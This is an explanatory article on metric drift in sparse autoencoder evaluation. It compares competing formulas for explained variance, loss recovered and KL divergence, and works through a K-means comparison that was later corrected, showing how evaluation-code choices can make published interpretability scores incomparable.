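# Metric drift in interpretability research: how changes in evaluation code make published scores incomparable

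## How sparse autoencoders are scored, and what metric drift is

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network, usually a large language model, computes its output. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the language model's internal numbers into pieces a person might be able to name. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and rank them by numerical scores. Metric drift occurs when a change in the code that computes a score changes the result for the same SAE. Two papers can then report scores that have the same name but aren't comparable.

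### What an SAE does to an activation

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token at every layer. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the list has 512 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because the same one is often large for a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have entries, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the directions interfere little because only a few concepts are active on any input.

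If that is right, it should be possible to take an activation vector apart into the few directions that make it up. An SAE is an attempt to learn how. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

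The activation vector **x** has *n* entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets nearly all of the results to exactly zero. The output **f**(**x**) has *M* entries, one for each unit, or latent, and *M* is much larger than *n*. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by its latent's direction (a column of the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub>), then adds up the products and a second offset to get the reconstruction **x̂**. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

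Training adjusts the matrices so that **x̂** is close to **x** while few latents are active. These aims conflict, and SAE designs balance them differently. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest values and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every value below a threshold it learns for each latent. Lieberum's team at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents, and released them as Gemma Scope. Researchers often use these SAEs to study metric drift.

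### Scoring without an answer key

This training does not force the latents to match the concepts that the language model uses. Researchers want to know whether they match, but there is no list of the model's concepts to check them against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives this as the reason that SAEs are harder to benchmark than most machine-learning systems.

Researchers can check SAEs against known answers by using board-game models or synthetic data instead of real language models. Some train SAEs on models that play board games, where the state of the board is known. Chanin used synthetic data, mixing 16,384 known directions a few at a time into artificial activations. The SAEs had access only to the mixtures, so Chanin could check afterwards how well they had recovered the directions. This is a good test of whether a score reflects actual recovery on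 synthetic data. The correct features of a real language model are still unknown, and Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

Researchers mainly use three kinds of proxy to score SAEs. Reconstruction scores compare the reconstruction **x̂** with the original activation **x**. Common ones are explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces, and its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An explained variance of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Sparsity scores count active latents, and the standard one is L0, the average number active per token. For downstream scores, researchers replace the real activation in the language model with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.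 They report the damage either as delta loss, the increase in the model's prediction error, or as loss recovered, which places the result on a scale from total failure, usually defined by replacing the activation with zeros (zero ablation), to no damage.

These families can lead to different conclusions about the same SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same everywhere, but delta loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, than for SAEs on the outputs of individual components. They conjecture that even a small error in the residual stream does a lot of harm because all later layers depend on it. An SAE can also score well despite a poor reconstruction. In some language models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound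 Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction.

Partly for these reasons, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations that has become the standard. It keeps L0 and loss recovered and adds tests closer to what SAE users want. One checks whether a few latents are enough to classify a text by topic or language. Another, the autointerpretability score, measures how well a language model's written explanation of a latent predicts when that latent fires.

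### Why researchers compare curves

A fidelity score means little without a sparsity score. Karvonen and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard method that re-expresses data along its main axes, as a baseline. It reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about as large as the number of entries in the vector, so the result is no sparser than the original. They also describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. In theory it could reconstruct everything perfectly, but nobody would learn anything from it.

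The usual remedy is to train each design several times at different levels of sparsity, plot each SAE's fidelity against its L0, and compare the curves. Papers use these comparisons to support claims for new designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, report that their Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as the older design for comparable fidelity. Karvonen and colleagues advise covering L0 values from 20 to 200, since many scores change with sparsity, and an SAE that scores better in a comparison at a single point may do so only because it is less sparse.

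Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, object that the curve treats L0 as a free choice, even though an SAE with the wrong L0 fails to separate the model's underlying features. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". In their results, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, does slightly worse than the other SAEs on the curve but performs best on five of the eight evaluations.

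Metric drift can change both coordinates of a point on the curve, because evaluation code computes both. If the code starts to count a different set of tokens, an SAE's point can move sideways as well as up or down, and a small move may carry it across a competitor's curve.

### From text to a single number

The evaluation pipeline is everything that happens between raw text and the reported score. Each step involves at least one choice.

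1. The evaluator picks a body of text. Web pages, books and code produce different activations.
2. The code cuts the text into sequences of tokens. Length matters here, because language models tend to predict later tokens in a sequence better than early ones, and short sequences contain proportionally more early ones. The code may also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front.
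3. The language model runs, and the code records activations at one layer and one site within it.
4. The code drops some tokens from the count, or keeps them all. The BOS token is the notorious case, since its activation is often far larger than any other. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that including the first position moved the explained variance of one Gemma Scope SAE from 0.863 to −3.5. (A negative value means that the reconstruction does worse than guessing the average.)
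5. The code brings the activations to the scale that the SAE expects. Lieberum and colleagues scale activations during training and afterwards fold the scaling constant into the SAE's weights, so that the finished SAE takes raw activations. Other SAEs may still need the scaling. A mistake in either direction tests the SAE on inputs of a size that it never had in training.
6. The SAE encodes and decodes. For a downstream score the reconstruction goes back into the model, and the evaluator must also decide what counts as total failure: zeros, or perhaps the average activation.
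7. A formula turns the outputs into a score. For explained variance alone, more than one formula is in use.
8. The code averages over tokens, sequences or batches, and the evaluator decides how many of them to run. Even the batch size can matter. The package page for *SAE Bench* recommends keeping it constant across all the SAEs in a comparison, because some evaluations give slightly different results when it varies.

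Two of the best-documented pipelines in the field differ at several of these steps.

| Setting | Lieberum and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data | OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages |
| Sequence length | 1,024 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Sequences | 2,048 for all scores | 3,200 for loss, 32,000 for sparsity |
| Tokens before filtering | About 2.1 million | About 0.4 million for loss, 4.1 million for sparsity |
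| Special tokens | Left out | Left out |
| Main downstream score | Delta loss | Loss recovered |

Both sets of choices are reasonable. But Karvonen and colleagues also ran their suite on Gemma Scope SAEs, so those SAEs have L0 values from two pipelines, which used different text cut to different lengths.

Readers can account for such differences only if the paper states them, and even careful papers leave gaps. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies 128-token OpenWebText sequences and the same sample counts as SAEBench, but it defines explained variance in words, as the fraction of the variance that the reconstruction captures, which fits more than one formula.

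### Metric drift and its neighbours

Metric drift is a change in a reported score caused by a change in the evaluation pipeline, while the object being evaluated stays the same. It is easy to confuse with two other causes of score changes.

Reseed noise is the slight variation in an SAE's score when the same evaluation code runs with different random seeds. It occurs because many evaluations involve chance, for example in which latents or texts they sample. Chanin measured it by running each of six SAEBench evaluations five times on one Gemma Scope SAE. Averaging over more runs reduces reseed noise but not metric drift, because code that wrongly counts the BOS token does so in every run.

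Scores can also change because the SAE itself has changed, which is what they are supposed to detect. This can happen at the same time as metric drift. *SAEBench*, a December 2024 blog post (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) that preceded the team's paper, reported that basic ReLU SAEs suffered less than others from feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over part of its role. After the team retrained these SAEs with a better recipe, the ReLU design came out worst. They attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents, which never fire. If so, the reversal came from the SAEs rather than from metric drift. But the thresholds inside the absorption metric also differ between the blog post and the paper, so subtracting the old absorption scores from the new ones would mix the two effects.

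Metric drift comes about in three ways. The first is a change to a single codebase over time. SAELens, a widely used library for training and evaluating SAEs, has an option to put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of each sequence. According to the library's release notes, Decode Research's *Releases* (2025), this option did not work properly with unjoined texts until a fix on 8 October 2025. Someone who used the option with such texts before and after the fix could have fed the model different tokens under identical settings. The notes include no scores from before and after, so the size of any effect is unknown.

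Drift can also arise between two codebases that use the same name for different calculations. Explained variance is the standard example. This can happen even if neither codebase changes, and the discrepancy appears only when someone compares their scores.

The last way is the easiest to miss. A library can offer several ways to start the same job, called entry points, and their defaults can differ. SAELens lets users evaluate an SAE by calling a Python function, `run_evals()`, or by running a terminal command. The two had different defaults until Decode Research aligned them on 10 October 2025. Before that, two colleagues with the same version of the library and the same SAE could have run different evaluations without changing any settings.

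Most of the evidence on metric drift concerns SAEs, and the size of the drift may not be the same for other methods. The problem probably extends beyond SAEs, though. Noël points to earlier work on activation patching, where the choice of metric and baseline changed researchers' conclusions. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the model matter.

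Even a small shift in scores matters because SAE designs mostly differ by small margins. Chanin describes progress in the field as a series of small comparisons (a new sparsity penalty, a different activation function) in which each paper argues from the proxy scores and later work builds on whichever variant scored better. An error of a point or two can therefore change which variant gets adopted.

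RAVEL, one of the SAEBench evaluations, tests whether editing latents can change one fact in a model's output without changing related facts. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still name French as the language spoken there. After the edit, the code can either add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct or leave it out. Karvonen and colleagues leave it out because adding it back often lowered the RAVEL disentanglement score by about 0.02. On the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested, a difference of 0.004 in that score between two single runs exceeds the noise from changing the random seed. Two teams that handled this step differently could therefore get scores for the same SAE that differ by roughly five times that amount. Repeating the runs would make each team more confident in its own score without resolving the disagreement.

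## Competing formulas for explained variance

At least five formulas are called explained variance. Four of them have some merit, but the fifth leaves out a subtraction, which is an easy mistake to make.

### The five formulas

Each formula below gives the FVU, which is one minus the explained variance. For token *t*, write

$$e_t = \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert^2, \qquad v_t = \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2$$

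Here *e* is the squared error of the reconstruction. The vector **μ** is the mean activation over all *T* tokens, so *v* is the squared error from guessing the mean.

Formula A adds everything up and divides once:

$$\text{FVU}_A = \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t v_t}$$

Formula A extends the textbook definition from single numbers to vectors. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) print it in full in *Aligned Training*, where they test a method that couples each latent's encoder and decoder directions. The formula also fits how people train SAEs. The basic training loss, as Karvonen and colleagues write it, is the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, so it directly penalizes the formula's numerator. The drawback is that a few tokens far from the mean can determine the score, because they leave more room for error.

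Formula B divides for each token separately and then averages:

$$\text{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{e_t}{v_t}$$

Stefan Heimersheim, a research scientist at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found this formula in the code of SAELens and SAEBench. The code sums the squares over the entries of each activation vector, divides, and then averages over tokens. The formula is easy to mistake for formula A there because the code sums the squares before dividing.

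The two formulas average the same per-token ratios with different weights. Formula A can be rewritten as

$$\text{FVU}_A = \sum_t \frac{v_t}{\sum_s v_s} \cdot \frac{e_t}{v_t}$$

so a token counts in proportion to its squared distance from the mean. Under formula B every token counts the same, which gives tokens near the mean far more influence than they have under formula A. Heimersheim describes formula B as roughly an average of relative improvements, and could not think of a natural quantity that it measures.

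Formula C does for the entries of the vector what formula B does for tokens. It computes an FVU for each of the *n* entries and averages them:

$$\text{FVU}_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_t (x_{t,i} - \hat{x}_{t,i})^2}{\sum_t (x_{t,i} - \mu_i)^2}$$

Formula C gives an entry that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies enormously. This can be useful because a few huge entries can otherwise hide a poor reconstruction of the rest. However, it also makes the result depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating the whole activation space preserves every distance, so the results of formulas A and B stay the same, but the result of formula C changes.

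Formula D compares variances:

$$\text{FVU}_D = \frac{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(x_i)}$$

It looks like formula C because it handles the entries one at a time, but it sums over them before dividing. Two recent papers define explained variance this way: Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. What sets it apart from formula A is that a variance measures spread around an average. If an SAE misses every activation by the same vector, the errors have no spread and formula D gives a perfect score. The exact relation is

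$$\text{FVU}_A = \text{FVU}_D + \frac{\lVert \text{mean error} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } v_t}$$

where the mean error is the average of **x** − **x̂** over all tokens. FVU under formula D can therefore never exceed FVU under formula A.

The two formulas should nearly agree on text like the training data, because the decoder has an offset that can absorb a constant error. On unfamiliar text, or with activations at the wrong scale, a constant error can return. This error can matter when an evaluator puts the reconstruction back into the language model, because the error goes in with it. Otherwise, one could argue that it is harmless, since adjusting the offset fixes it and it has no bearing on whether the latents follow the changes in the activations. Both papers also report a measure that a constant error would affect. Chaudhry and colleagues give the mean squared error, and Luo and colleagues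 give the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction.

The fifth version is formula A without the mean subtraction. Its denominator is the sum of the squared lengths of the activations:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{uncentred}} = \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t \rVert^2} = \text{FVU}_A \times \frac{\bar{v}}{\bar{v} + \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}$$

with *v̄* for the mean of *v* over the tokens. Unless the mean happens to be zero, the denominator is too large and the SAE looks better than it is. The multiplier depends only on the activations, so every method tested on the same activations gets the same discount. Rankings survive as long as everyone in the comparison makes the same mistake.

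### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, four tokens have squared distances from the mean of 100, 100, 4 and 4. SAE 1 reconstructs them with squared errors of 10, 10, 2 and 2, and SAE 2 with squared errors of 14, 14, 0.8 and 0.8. SAE 2 therefore does worse on the two tokens far from the mean and better on the two near it.

Formula A divides the total error by the total squared distance, which is 208. The errors add up to 24 for SAE 1 and 29.6 for SAE 2, so SAE 1 has the lower FVU, at 0.115 against 0.142. Formula B divides each token's error by its squared distance and averages the ratios. The ratios for SAE 1 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.30. For SAE 2 they are 0.14, 0.14, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.17, so SAE 2 now has a much lower FVU. The ranking reverses because the far tokens have 96% of the weight under formula A and half of it under formula B.

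The other formulas depend on the positions of the tokens as well as their distances. Suppose each activation has two entries, the tokens lie at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) relative to the mean, and each error points along the same axis as its token. Formula C then gives the same numbers as formula B. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes it give the same numbers as formula A instead, which changes which SAE scores higher even though the SAEs are the same.

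Formula D ignores the mean error, so the signs of the errors matter. Suppose the errors of SAE 1 cancel out across tokens, while SAE 2 misses both far tokens in one common direction and both near tokens in another. The FVU of SAE 1 stays at 0.115, but that of SAE 2 drops from 0.142 to 0.071 because half of its squared error comes from the mean error.

| Formula | FVU of SAE 1 | FVU of SAE 2 | Winner |
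|---|---|---|---|
| A: total error over total variance | 0.115 | 0.142 | SAE 1 |
| B: ratio per token, then averaged | 0.30 | 0.17 | SAE 2 |
| C: ratio per entry, then averaged | 0.30 | 0.17 | SAE 2 |
| C, after rotating the axes by 45° | 0.115 | 0.142 | SAE 1 |
| D: variance of the error over variance of the data | 0.115 | 0.071 | SAE 2 |
| A without mean subtraction, if the mean has squared length 48 | 0.060 | 0.074 | SAE 1 |

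The numbers are contrived so that the winner changes. Real SAEs rarely differ this much in where they make their errors, but a real comparison did go wrong in this way.

### The K-means comparison

Heimersheim asked whether high explained variance is good evidence for the superposition hypothesis. An SAE compresses the 512 entries of a Pythia-70M activation into about 100 active latents and still reproduces most of the variance, but this may be only because the activations fall into clusters that the SAE exploits.

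K-means clustering can help check whether an SAE's explained variance is evidence that activations are sums of directions. It sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. In SAE terms, the centres form the dictionary and exactly one latent is active per token, so L0 is 1. If K-means explained as much variance as an SAE with dozens of active latents, the SAE's score would be weak evidence for that claim.

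Heimersheim ran K-means on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters, matching the dictionary sizes of the SAEBench team's SAEs for those layers. The clustering scores came from Heimersheim's own code, while the SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their benchmark results. Heimersheim's first write-up, posted on LessWrong in *StefanHex's Shortform*, reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. A hybrid method, which removes the top few principal components and then clusters the remainder, beat the SAEs at most levels of sparsity.

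Heimersheim took some care to make the two sets of scores comparable. Both pipelines used OpenWebText, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. The post warned that the comparison might still be "apples to oranges" because of something overlooked, and two such oversights later came to light.

Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce the result and got only 60% explained variance. Engels traced part of the gap to the denominator, where Heimersheim's code did not subtract the mean. The other problem was that Neuronpedia's scores used formula B, while the clustering code used a version of formula A. After correcting both, Heimersheim reported that K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as the basic SAEs and less than the better ones, which often exceed 90%. The hybrid now did about as well as the basic SAEs. Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result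 was not evidence for or against SAEs.

### What each correction changed

In the summary of changes, Heimersheim calls the missing mean a minor error that barely affected the results, and the mismatch of formulas a major one. The logs record each clustering score before and after a correction, which allows a more exact account.

| Layer | Clusters | Explained variance, original | Explained variance, corrected | Original FVU ÷ corrected FVU |
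|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.8887 | 0.8568 | 0.777 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.9020 | 0.8740 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.8044 | 0.7197 | 0.698 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.8261 | 0.7509 | 0.698 |

Heimersheim posted these pairs right after adding the mean subtraction, and the arithmetic confirms that they reflect only that correction. Leaving out the mean subtraction multiplies every FVU in a layer by the same number, whatever the method. The last column shows this pattern, which also holds for the hybrids. Across the 36 logged runs that use fewer than 500 principal components, the ratio stays between 0.776 and 0.779 in layer 3 and between 0.698 and 0.699 in layer 4. (With 500 components, the FVU is so close to zero that rounding makes the ratio unreliable.) A switch between formulas A and B would hardly produce such a constant ratio, because its effect depends on which tokens a method reconstructs badly.

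Engels's figures fit as well. Engels got 60% with the mean subtracted and 72% with Heimersheim's original formula, so the FVU under the original formula is 0.70 times the FVU with the mean subtracted. If the original code subtracted nothing, the ratios imply that the mean accounts for about 22% of the average squared length of an activation in layer 3 and 30% in layer 4.

The corrected K-means scores run from 0.7197 to 0.8740, matching the 72 to 87% in the final post. So the missing mean accounts for the entire fall in the clustering scores, about 3 points in layer 3 and 8 in layer 4. The second correction changed only the SAE scores, which Heimersheim recomputed with formula A so that every point on the plot used the same definition. The logged pairs don't include this change. It must have raised the SAE scores, at least in layer 3, because a 3-point drop for clustering could hardly turn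 a clear win over most SAEs into a loss to the better ones.

Subtracting the mean fixed an error in one team's code that a reader could have found from that code alone. The conflict between formulas A and B, however, arose only when the two were compared.

Engels and Adam Karvonen, first author of the SAEBench paper, suggested loading the cluster centres into SAEBench as if they were an SAE, so that everything is scored with one program. Heimersheim agreed to follow this safer procedure, which works for any method that can be written as a dictionary with an encoder. It ensures that both sides of the comparison use the same formula, though it doesn't settle which formula is best.

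### Bug or definition

When Heimersheim posted a warning about the competing formulas, one commenter doubted that formula B was a definition at all and called it a bug. The commenter's first reason was that formula B does not give a fraction of the variance, which is literally true because the total variance does not appear in the formula.

The second reason was that the denominators can be zero or close to it. Suppose one token in a thousand has a squared distance of 0.01 from the mean, and the SAE reconstructs it with a squared error of 0.5. Its ratio is 50, which adds 0.05 to the FVU of the whole set. Under formula A its contribution would be negligible. Tokens so close to the mean may be rare in practice, but formula B doesn't limit how much each one can add to the FVU.

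Heimersheim had the impression that people saw the formulas as alternative definitions, rather than seeing one as right and the other as a bug. There is a case for this view, since formula A can give a high score to an SAE that reconstructs a few extreme tokens well and most tokens badly. Someone who wants to know how well an SAE handles a typical token may prefer to count tokens equally. But the commenter's argument about the name is stronger, because a reader who sees "explained variance" will assume formula A or something close to it. Heimersheim also preferred formula A and contacted the SAEBench authors about changing the code or offering both options.

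Heimersheim's most useful observation bears on how much harm formula B does. In a plot of many SAEs, the FVUs under the two formulas were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio differed between layer 3 and layer 4. Heimersheim's explanation is that the choice of denominator adds only noise and a common scale as long as a method performs no better or worse on tokens near the mean. The algebra bears this out if "performs" refers to squared error. When the squared errors have no relation to the distances from the mean,

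$$\text{FVU}_B \approx \text{FVU}_A \times \bar{v} \times \overline{\left(\frac{1}{v}\right)}$$

where the bars stand for averages over tokens. The multiplier depends only on the activations. It equals 1 if all tokens are equally far from the mean and grows as the distances become more uneven. In the worked example it would be 6.76. Since every SAE in a layer gets the same multiplier, their order stays the same. Another layer has a different spread of distances and therefore a different multiplier.

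The two SAEs in the worked example don't meet the condition, because their errors depend on the distance from the mean. Formula B multiplies the FVU of SAE 1 by 2.6 and that of SAE 2 by only 1.2. A similar but smaller difference might appear between real designs that distribute their latents differently. Luo and colleagues describe a BatchTopK SAE as keeping the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token, unlike in a TopK SAE. If a BatchTopK SAE activates more latents on tokens with large activations, it will tend to do relatively well under formula A and relatively badly under formula B.

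Some code might compute formula A separately for each batch and then average the results, which can move the score toward formula B. For SAE 1, with the overall mean fixed and two tokens per batch, the average is 0.115, as under formula A, if each batch has one far and one near token. If the two far tokens share one batch and the two near tokens share the other, the average is 0.30, as under formula B. With one token per batch, the calculation is the same as formula B. Large, well-shuffled batches should keep the result close to formula A, but the scores in a paper that prints formula A may still differ slightly from what that formula would give.

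### Which comparisons hold up

Scores for SAEs on the same layer, computed with the same codebase, are mostly safe to compare under either formula. Heimersheim also notes that the choice of formula matters little if one sticks to it. But the two formulas' scores are only "roughly proportional", so they could rank SAEs with close scores differently. Where two designs differ by about a point of explained variance, it would be worth computing both formulas to see whether the order holds.

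Comparisons between layers are riskier, even within one codebase. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.10 under formula A in each of two layers, with multipliers of 1.5 and 2. Formula B then gives 0.15 and 0.20. A reader could conclude that the second layer is harder to reconstruct, although the difference comes entirely from how unevenly the activations are spread around their mean.

Explained variance scores from different codebases can't be meaningfully compared until someone has checked the formulas, even if the other benchmark settings match. Brzozowski and Chung follow the SAEBench protocol in their choice of models and layers, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with OpenWebText as the evaluation text. They also report better reconstruction than SAEs trained by the SAEBench team. That comparison is sound if the same program scored both sets of SAEs. But a reader who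 compared an explained variance from their paper with a formula B score for the same layer would repeat Heimersheim's mistake. Brzozowski and Chung print their formula, so the reader could at least notice the mismatch.

Some mismatches can be repaired after publication. Converting an uncentred score to formula A requires only the mean and variance of the activations, which anyone with the language model and the text can compute. Converting from formula D also requires the SAE's mean error. Chaudhry and colleagues report enough to calculate formula A directly, by dividing their mean squared error by the total variance of the same activations. Converting between formulas A and B, in either direction, requires the error on every token, which in practice means running the SAE again.

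### Averaging over layers

The same choice arises across layers for crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs that reconstruct activations from several layers at once with one shared set of latents. Each layer has its own errors and variance, and the evaluator has to combine them. A reader of Heimersheim's warning had been computing an FVU for each layer and taking the mean, but asked whether it would be better to concatenate the layers' vectors and compute a single FVU.

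Joining the vectors weights each layer by its variance, just as formula A weights tokens by their distance from the mean. Suppose one layer has a variance of 10 and an FVU of 0.40, and another has a variance of 990 and an FVU of 0.05. The joined vector has an FVU of 0.054, which is close to the second layer's and hides the poor reconstruction of the first. The plain mean of the two FVUs is 0.225, which is not close to either layer's value but does at least show that there is a problem.

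The reader was advised to compute each layer's FVU separately instead of joining the vectors, because layers may differ greatly in the size and variance of their activations. The advice was to average the scores only if they are similar, and otherwise to report every layer on its own. Reporting every layer takes more space in a paper, but it is the only option that lets a later reader calculate the mean or, with the layers' variances, the joined score.

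## Competing definitions of downstream loss and sparsity

Explained variance depends only on the distance between a reconstruction and the original activation. Downstream scores are computed from the language model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token in the text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0.

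### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered takes three runs of the language model on the same text. The first is untouched, the second has the SAE's reconstructions spliced in, and the third has the activations wiped out. Call the three losses *H*<sub>orig</sub>, *H*<sub>SAE</sub> and *H*<sub>base</sub>. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the score as

$$1 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

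while Karvonen and colleagues write

$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{base}}}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_{\text{base}}}$$

These are the same quantity. Putting the first form over a single denominator gives

$$\frac{(H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{orig}}) - (H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}})}{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

and flipping the sign of the top and the bottom gives the second. Both papers also use zero ablation for the baseline run. But the formula works with any baseline, and Chaudhry and colleagues replace the activations with their average over the batch instead.

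Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and an SAE raises it to 3.2. Zero ablation raises it to 12.0, and mean ablation to 7.0. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.2/9 = 97.8% of the loss relative to zero ablation and 1 − 0.2/4 = 95% relative to mean ablation. Delta loss, the increase over the original loss, is 0.2 in both cases. Two worse SAEs at the same site would score as follows.

| Delta loss | Loss recovered, zero ablation (12.0) | Loss recovered, mean ablation (7.0) |
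|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.4 | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| 1.0 | 88.9% | 75.0% |

The score is 100% minus the ratio of the SAE's damage to the baseline's damage, so a more destructive baseline pushes every SAE's score closer to 100%. A loss of 12.0 is about what a model would get by guessing at random among 160,000 tokens, so a baseline with that loss is easy to beat. The ranking of the three SAEs doesn't change, because they share a denominator, but 97.8% and 95.6% look nearly tied even though the second SAE does twice the damage of the first.

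Chaudhry and colleagues give further reasons against zero ablation. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and it can disrupt how the model encodes token positions, so the loss it causes partly reflects how unusual the input is. The mean activation is a more realistic replacement and a stricter baseline. However, it needs a definition because, unlike the zero vector, it depends on the text and tokens included, and a batch mean changes from batch to batch.

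*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes the score as ranging from 0 to 1, which is usually true, but the formula doesn't enforce these limits. The score falls below 0 if an SAE raises the loss more than the baseline does, and rises above 1 if the SAE lowers the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a score above 1 at an attention site in layer 27 of Gemma-7B. Their text differed from the model's pretraining data, and on that text even mean ablation at this site reduced the loss.

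If the baseline there had been mean ablation, the denominator would have been negative. Say the original loss is 3.00 and mean ablation lowers it to 2.95. An SAE with a loss of 2.98 would get 60%, and a worse one with a loss of 3.05 would get 200%. Evaluators should at least check that the baseline clearly raises the loss before dividing by the difference.

Averaging raises the same problem as it does for explained variance. The documentation page for AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric*, part of another SAE library, gives a formula that computes a score for each validation item and averages the scores. The code on the same page sums the losses across items first, then computes a single score. All items in the page's example have identical losses, so both methods give 0.6667. But if the original, spliced and zero-ablated losses are 2, 3 and 5 for one item and 4, 4.5 and 14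 for another, the formula gives 0.81 and the code gives 0.88.

### Delta loss, KL divergence and equivalent compute

Lieberum and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline by making delta loss their main fidelity score for Gemma Scope. But readers have no scale for judging it, since an increase of 0.2 could be trivial in one model and serious in another. Delta loss also depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so an SAE can change how the model distributes probability among the other tokens without affecting the score.

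KL divergence compares the whole prediction. If the original model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the spliced model gives it *q*(*v*), then

$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is the one that comes next. Delta loss is zero because both models give that token the same probability, but the KL divergence is 0.19. The order of the two predictions also matters, since swapping them gives 0.17. Chaudhry and colleagues print the formula with the original model first, so the order they used is clear.

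KL divergence penalizes any change an SAE makes to the model's output probabilities, including those of wrong tokens. It is debatable whether a good SAE should preserve all of these, since some of that detail may be noise that nobody wants to explain.

If the next token were drawn at random from the original model's own predictions, the expected delta loss would equal the KL divergence. The two measures differ only because real text doesn't follow those predictions exactly. This is also why an SAE can lower the loss: on text that the model predicts badly, a distorted prediction may happen to be better, which improves delta loss but still raises KL divergence.

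Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report both measures but object that raw loss is hard to interpret. They propose measuring the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE spliced in. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 with this SAE spliced in has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

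The two figures for the same SAE differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. The compute figure better indicates how much of the model's ability is missing, but calculating it requires the losses of a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Gao and colleagues had these, but most researchers don't. The compute figure is also calculated from the loss, so, like delta loss, it reflects only the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

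| Measure | What it needs besides the SAE run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
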